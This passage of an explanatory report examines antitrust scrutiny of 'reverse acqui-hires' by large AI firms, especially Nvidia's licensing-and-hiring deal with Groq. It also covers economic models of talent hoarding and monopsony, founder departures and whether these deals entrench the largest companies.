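In January 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said in his *Keynote Address* (2026) to an antitrust conference that companies might be structuring these deals to avoid the reporting requirement. He also warned that large firms could hire talent merely to keep it from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor." The next day, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies were trying to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He said that no single rule would fit every deal but that the FTC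 might issue guidance.

On 4 February, Warren and colleagues, all Democrats, urged the DOJ and the FTC to scrutinise such deals and "block or reverse" any that broke the law. Omeed Assefi, acting head of the DOJ's antitrust division, told Godoy of Reuters on 18 March that conduct aimed at avoiding merger review was a "red flag". The next day, a senior FTC staff member argued that reverse acqui-hires clearly involve acquiring assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting requirement (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026).

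These statements are hard to reconcile with the FTC's long-standing position that hiring and non-exclusive licences are not reportable. Officials could argue that hiring and licensing together should be treated differently from either alone, or that "assets" has a wider meaning in Section 7 than in the reporting rules. But a company that had relied on the FTC's position would have strong grounds to object to a fine. In summer 2026 Torys was still suggesting that companies lobby for clear rules.

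### Nvidia and Groq

The largest of these deals is Nvidia's with Groq, a chip startup. Nvidia has roughly 90 percent of the market for the high-end data-centre processors used to train and run AI models, according to Warren and Blumenthal (2026). Groq designs chips only for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Groq has said its chips can be up to ten times as energy-efficient as the kind of processor Nvidia makes.

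Nvidia and Groq announced on 24 December 2025 that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to Groq's chip technology. Nvidia also hired Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff, including the core engineering team. Groq said it would continue as an independent company under a new chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). It kept its cloud service and the right to license its technology to others.

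The senators and HSF Kramer give the price as $20 billion, as did early press coverage, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts it at $17 billion. Both are more than 100 times the reporting threshold.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees that the company planned to integrate Groq's processors into its products, and in March 2026 it announced an inference processor that used Groq's technology. This makes it harder to dismiss the licence as a pretext for paying Groq's investors. It also makes the deal more important for competition, since Nvidia gained working technology in a market where it faced more rivals.

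On 19 March Warren and Blumenthal asked Huang whether Nvidia had chosen the deal's structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, and what share of Groq's workforce it had hired. They wrote that the deal would give Nvidia "all of Groq's assets", an exaggeration, since Groq still owns its technology and runs its cloud service. They argued more convincingly that the technology is worth less to other companies now that the engineers who would have improved it work for Nvidia. They also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips but the talks ended after the Nvidia deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia.

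The New York Times reported on 9 September 2026 that the DOJ was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its licensing deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the DOJ had opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced in December 2025 and had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The DOJ had reached no conclusion and might clear the companies, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*. No outcome was public by early December 2026.

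A spokesperson for Nvidia called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the spokesperson defended the result without explaining why Nvidia chose the deal's structure. Stanciuc also suggested that the DOJ might struggle because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company. The lack of a transfer is a smaller obstacle than showing that Nvidia acquired assets at all, because American merger law also covers asset purchases that leave the seller independent.

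The Times reported that the DOJ could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to seek to unwind the deal. That is legally plausible, because the DOJ could win a fine by showing that Nvidia should have reported the deal, without proving any harm to competition. To undo the deal, it would probably need to win a Section 7 case. Even then, a court could cancel the licence but could hardly order the engineers to go back to Groq. A fine for a full year's violation would be about a tenth of one percent of the deal's price.

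### Is it evasion?

*Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, published in the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, argues that these deals avoid a filing but not a review, because the authorities regularly examine unreported deals and can sue after closing. This is legally correct, and the reported inquiries suggest that the authorities notice deals this prominent.

But the newsletter accepts that the structure benefits the buyer by letting it close quickly and with certainty. The authorities must then challenge a completed deal, for which judges tend to expect evidence of actual harm, and this also helps the buyer. Under the FTC staff's test, a benefit like quick closing can make a structure an avoidance device. The newsletter argues that most buyers would have chosen the same structure anyway, but gives little evidence about what any particular buyer would have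 done.

The second advantage is considerable, because a startup's prospects are hard to reconstruct years later. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, using the law against monopolies. It lost after a trial in which the judge found that Meta's services had come to resemble TikTok and YouTube. The National Association of Attorneys General points out that the ruling did not establish what Instagram would have become on its own.

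Section 7 is easier to use in one respect, because the government only has to show that harm is probable. In a 2023 ruling on Illumina and GRAIL, a federal appeals court accepted that companies developing cancer tests were already competing, although only one had begun selling a test. A startup's lack of revenue therefore doesn't rule out a case. The authorities would still need evidence, such as product plans and internal documents, that the startup was likely to become a serious competitor.

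Defenders of the deals also argue that workers are free to change jobs. Truth on the Market's *Acquihires and Antitrust* argues that a transfer of talent usually affects market structure too briefly to violate Section 7. This is persuasive for ordinary hiring, which antitrust law generally encourages. American authorities penalise employers for agreeing not to recruit each other's staff, so they would need a good reason to penalise recruiting itself.

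Pittock, writing in ProMarket, replies that in frontier AI the team may be the competitor, and that a few engineers leaving the buyer later would not recreate the startup. She probably overstates how much of a startup's strength lies in its team. She says computing power is increasingly available to buy, but its cost was a main reason the startups of 2024 gave up on training large models. Still, the freedom to change jobs does not explain the whole transaction, because only Inflection and its shareholders could license its technology and waive their claims.

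The companies' best defence against a fine is that the FTC has long treated hiring and non-exclusive licences as unreportable. The FTC could remove that defence for future deals by changing its reporting rules, an option WilmerHale lists. The 2015 ruling on drug patents offers some support for a rule limited to one industry. Such a change would let the authorities examine a deal before the engineers left the startup.

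## Do these deals entrench the largest firms?

The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. After the 2024 deals, Adept and Character.AI stopped developing large general-purpose models and Inflection turned to business customers, which left fewer independent developers. But within two years Amazon and Google had both lost the leaders they hired, and new AI companies kept raising hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody knows what the three startups would have done without the deals.

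Such a deal could harm competition by removing a future rival, by keeping scarce talent from other companies, or by weakening competition for workers.

### Removing a future rival

A large company may buy a startup to stop it from becoming a competitor. The best-known evidence comes from the drug industry, where research cited in *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) found that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of acquisitions were "killer acquisitions" of this kind. A reverse acqui-hire could have a similar effect even if the product survives. Inflection, for example, kept Pi but lost the people who would have built its successor.

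Christopher Stanton, a professor at Harvard Business School, doubts that the drug evidence applies to tech. At a May 2026 panel, summarised by McKee and Alhorr (2026) in *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, he argued that a buyer can shelve a drug patent more easily than a tech product, which may depend on open-source components and long-term contracts. He also said that new companies fail so often that it is hard to show that a particular startup would have become a serious competitor.

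That argument is strong for Inflection, given Pi's tiny market share, and weaker for Character.AI, whose chatbot was popular. It also applies better to single deals than to a series of them. A startup with a one-in-ten chance of becoming a major rival probably won't become one, but losing ten such startups means losing one major rival on average.

Laura-Lucia Richter of Google told the same panel that a startup with enough resources to compete could carry on under a non-exclusive licence. This argument is less convincing because the startup would still have lost its team.

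### Keeping talent from rivals

A company may also hire a team mainly because a competitor might otherwise get it. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, which they define as employing people who would be more productive elsewhere. They assume the startup works in an unrelated market and would never compete with the buyer, so that they can study hoarding separately from the loss of a future rival.

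In the model, two similar firms compete, and each may be a good or a poor match for the startup's team. If the match is good, the firm that takes on the team and the startup earn more together than they did apart. If the match is poor, that firm still becomes somewhat more efficient, but the gain is smaller than the profit the startup was making on its own. The other firm loses profit in both cases, and loses more if the match is good.

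One firm discovers the startup first and can make an offer. If it makes no offer, the other firm can hire the team, but will do so only if the match is good. The first firm knows whether it is a good match for the team, but not whether its competitor is.

The figures below are an illustration, calculated from invented inputs using Benkert and colleagues' formulas for two firms competing over how much to produce.

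| Illustration, in millions of dollars | Buyer's profit before paying for the startup | Competitor's profit | Startup's profit | Total benefit to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 23 |
| Poorly matched buyer | 16 | 6.25 | – | 21.1 |
| Well-matched buyer | 25 | 4 | – | 24.5 |

Suppose the first firm is a poor match. It has to pay the startup $9 million, the amount the startup would earn by staying independent. That leaves the firm with $7 million, less than the $9 million it makes now. But if it waits and its competitor is a good match, its profit falls to $4 million. If the chance of that is 50 percent, waiting yields an average of $6.5 million, so the firm does better by buying. It buys even though it and the startup earned $18 million apart and will earn only $16 million together.

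The firm breaks even when the chance of a well-matched competitor is 40 percent. The startup's profit plus the firm's current profit, minus what the firm would earn with a poorly matched team, is 2 (9 + 9 − 16). Dividing that by the 5 the firm would lose to a well-matched competitor (9 − 4) gives 40 percent.

Consumers lose the startup's product, which is worth $5 million to them in this example, but gain from the buyer's greater efficiency. When the chance of a good match is below 40 percent, only well-matched firms buy, and consumers benefit. Above about 56 percent, the gains from good matches outweigh the harm from hoarding. Deals hurt consumers on average only between those two figures. Benkert and colleagues doubt that regulators could estimate the chance of a good match precisely enough, and they leave open whether stricter scrutiny would do more good than harm.

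They also consider how hoarding affects staff in a recession. Firms that hoard hire more people at first, but this can lead to more layoffs later if the recession is likely to hit both the hoarding firm and its competitor. A firm that employed a team only to keep it from a competitor has no reason to continue once the competitor can no longer make good use of the team.

The model only partly fits the AI deals. Hoarding is most likely where there are few competitors, especially if a dominant firm faces a challenger. That fits AI, where only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. But hoarding is less likely when several buyers already know about the startup, or when the startup can bargain for a high price. The founders in these deals were well known, and Fortune (2024) reported that Adept had been in talks with Microsoft shortly before its deal with Amazon. Character.AI's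 investors made a large profit, which suggests a strong bargaining position. Pi and Character.AI's chatbot also stayed available, whereas in the model the startup's product disappears.

Stanton objects to the hoarding theory because people who join a company through an acqui-hire are about 25 percent more likely to leave in a given year than people it hires directly. Benkert and colleagues see higher turnover as consistent with their model, so the figure does not settle the matter. It does suggest that companies struggle to keep hired teams for long, but even two years could matter in a field where models go out of date quickly.

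### Weakening competition for workers

*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) suggests why a large company that wants only a startup's staff might also pay its shareholders. Buying the startup removes the other main bidder for its specialists. This gives the company monopsony power, the power of an employer that faces little competition for workers, and lets it pay the specialists less.

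Suppose an engineer's work is worth 10 to a startup and 11 to a large company. She enjoys working at the startup and would need 2 in extra pay to leave, and the lowest wage either employer can offer is 4. To hire her directly, the large company would have to offer 12, which is more than her work is worth to it. It could instead buy the startup for 6, the profit the owners would make by paying her 4, and then pay her 4 itself, spending 10 in total on work worth 11.

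The move leaves the engineer worse off and is wasteful. At the startup, her work and her enjoyment of it were together worth 12. Bar-Isaac and colleagues conclude that an acqui-hire can harm workers even if it has no effect on the market for the company's products.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not buy the startups, so the model does not apply directly. But the waiver Microsoft bought had a similar function, because it stopped Inflection from contesting the hiring. Inflection could still have offered its engineers more money to stay, but it was unlikely to outbid Microsoft.

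Richter replied that a theory of suppressed wages is hard to reconcile with complaints about how much AI researchers earn. But their pay might have been even higher with more bidders. Stronger evidence against the theory is that other companies later hired several of the people who had moved, which shows that the buyers had not removed the competition for them. Bar-Isaac and colleagues accept that competition between potential buyers makes acqui-hiring less attractive. But the later moves that drew attention involved founders, and the Bar-Isaac model may still apply to less prominent engineers.

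### The case for the deals

Defenders of the deals note that the startups were struggling to pay for their next models and might have lost their independence anyway. Richter argued that the benefits of combining talent with a large firm's resources usually outweigh the harms. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is plausible for startups that struggle to pay for their next models.

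A deal can also increase competition between large companies. Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and hiring Inflection's team, which had just trained its own model, gave Microsoft a possible alternative. Amazon was trying to catch up with the leading developers. If Inflection and Adept would have failed anyway, a stronger Microsoft or Amazon might have put more pressure on OpenAI than either startup could.

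Amazon used the Adept team. Luan led its AGI Lab, a research group Amazon set up in December 2024, according to GeekWire. The lab's first major release was Nova Act, a model and set of developer tools for building agents that do tasks in a web browser. Amazon unveiled it in March 2025 and made it generally available that December. Luan named Hertz and 1Password among Nova Act's customers.

This counts against the idea that Amazon only wanted to keep the team away from other companies. But Adept was already building agents to operate office software, so this does not show that the deal produced something new. The deal may have brought such a product to market faster, or only changed the name it was released under.

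At Google, Shazeer became one of three leaders of Gemini, the company's main family of AI models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. A better Gemini could increase competition with OpenAI in chatbots, but it may also help Google defend its dominance in search, since people can increasingly use chatbots instead.

### Did the hired founders stay?

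Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in December 2026, when *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered his appearance at a conference. Most of the five Adept co-founders Amazon hired stayed for less time. By February 2026, all except Kelsey Szot had left or announced that they were leaving. Erich Elsen left after four months and later worked at Databricks, while Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye left after about a year and joined Meta. Luan said he was leaving "to cook up something new".

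Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after he returned (Quartz, 2026). A study cited by Bar-Isaac and colleagues found that employees who joined a company through a startup acquisition stayed for 1.75 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for similar people hired directly. Shazeer and Luan each stayed about as long as the average employee in the first group.

These departures are evidence against lasting control by the companies that paid for the teams, but weaker evidence against concentration in the industry as a whole. Odena and Nye moved from one of the largest technology companies to another, and Shazeer joined OpenAI. Talent can move among a few leading companies without making it easier for a new one to compete with them.

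### Did new developers keep entering?

Investors continued to fund new AI developers. Humans&, a lab in San Francisco, raised $480 million in its first funding round in January 2026, at a valuation of about $4.48 billion, according to Johnivan's *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* (2026). In June, Flourish raised $500 million to develop models that use much less power than today's large language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). In August, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini with Shazeer, left Google with two colleagues to found Discovery Loop, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026).

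The deals did not stop researchers from leaving large companies or investors from backing those who did. But a large funding round is poor evidence that a startup will last. Inflection raised far more than Humans& or Flourish, and its team left less than a year later. New companies may also depend on the firms they hope to challenge. Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, was one of Flourish's investors.

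Reverse acqui-hires are also a small part of how the largest firms have grown. *Google's hidden empire* (Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson, 2025) counts more than 250 acquisitions by Google and almost 6,000 companies that it has invested in or otherwise supported. The European Commission has reviewed only four of the acquisitions since 2004. It approved three unconditionally and accepted commitments from Google in the fourth. It never reviewed Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, which later developed Gemini.

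If the largest firms' startup purchases fell between 2014 and 2024, that would not show that hiring deals had replaced them. Microsoft's deal with Inflection came only in March 2024, and there have been few prominent deals of this kind. Higher interest rates, tougher merger enforcement or a shift to minority investments could also have reduced purchases.

### The missing counterfactual

None of this evidence shows what would have happened without the deals. If Adept, for example, would otherwise have raised more money, Amazon's deal removed an independent developer. If it would have joined Microsoft, the deal may have spread talent more evenly among the largest firms. If it would have closed, the deal mainly kept part of the team together.

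Comparing the three startups with those that stayed independent would not show whether the deals entrenched the largest firms, because the independent ones were probably stronger to begin with. Startups that can raise money on good terms have less reason to accept such a deal. The arrival of new developers is just as hard to interpret. Without the deals, there might have been more of them, or fewer if investors had seen no way to recover their money.

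### Investors and the staff left behind

The deals also affect whether people want to fund or join the next startup. Investors in all three got at least roughly their money back. For a venture capital fund, that is much better than losing everything, but it doesn't provide the large gains the fund needs to cover its failures. Deals like Adept's could still encourage investment in AI developers, which need a lot of money before they have much revenue, by limiting investors' losses. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, warned on the same panel as Stanton and Richter that too much scrutiny could discourage investment by closing off this exit.

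Employees face a different risk, because the buyer chooses whom to hire. The Adept staff who moved to Amazon reportedly shared in retention bonuses, while the others stayed at a company that had lost its founders and most of its staff. Stanton acknowledged that startups may find it harder to recruit if candidates fear being left out of a future deal. He expects employment contracts to change, perhaps by adding terms like the "tag-along" rights that let smaller investors join a sale on the same terms as larger ones.

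Bar-Isaac and colleagues find that owning shares in a startup protects staff from the harm in their model only if the shares also give them some control over the deal. In a reverse acqui-hire, the founders leave and the company sells a licence, so a contract that pays out when someone buys the company may pay nothing. To protect the staff who stay, a contract would have to cover that case too.
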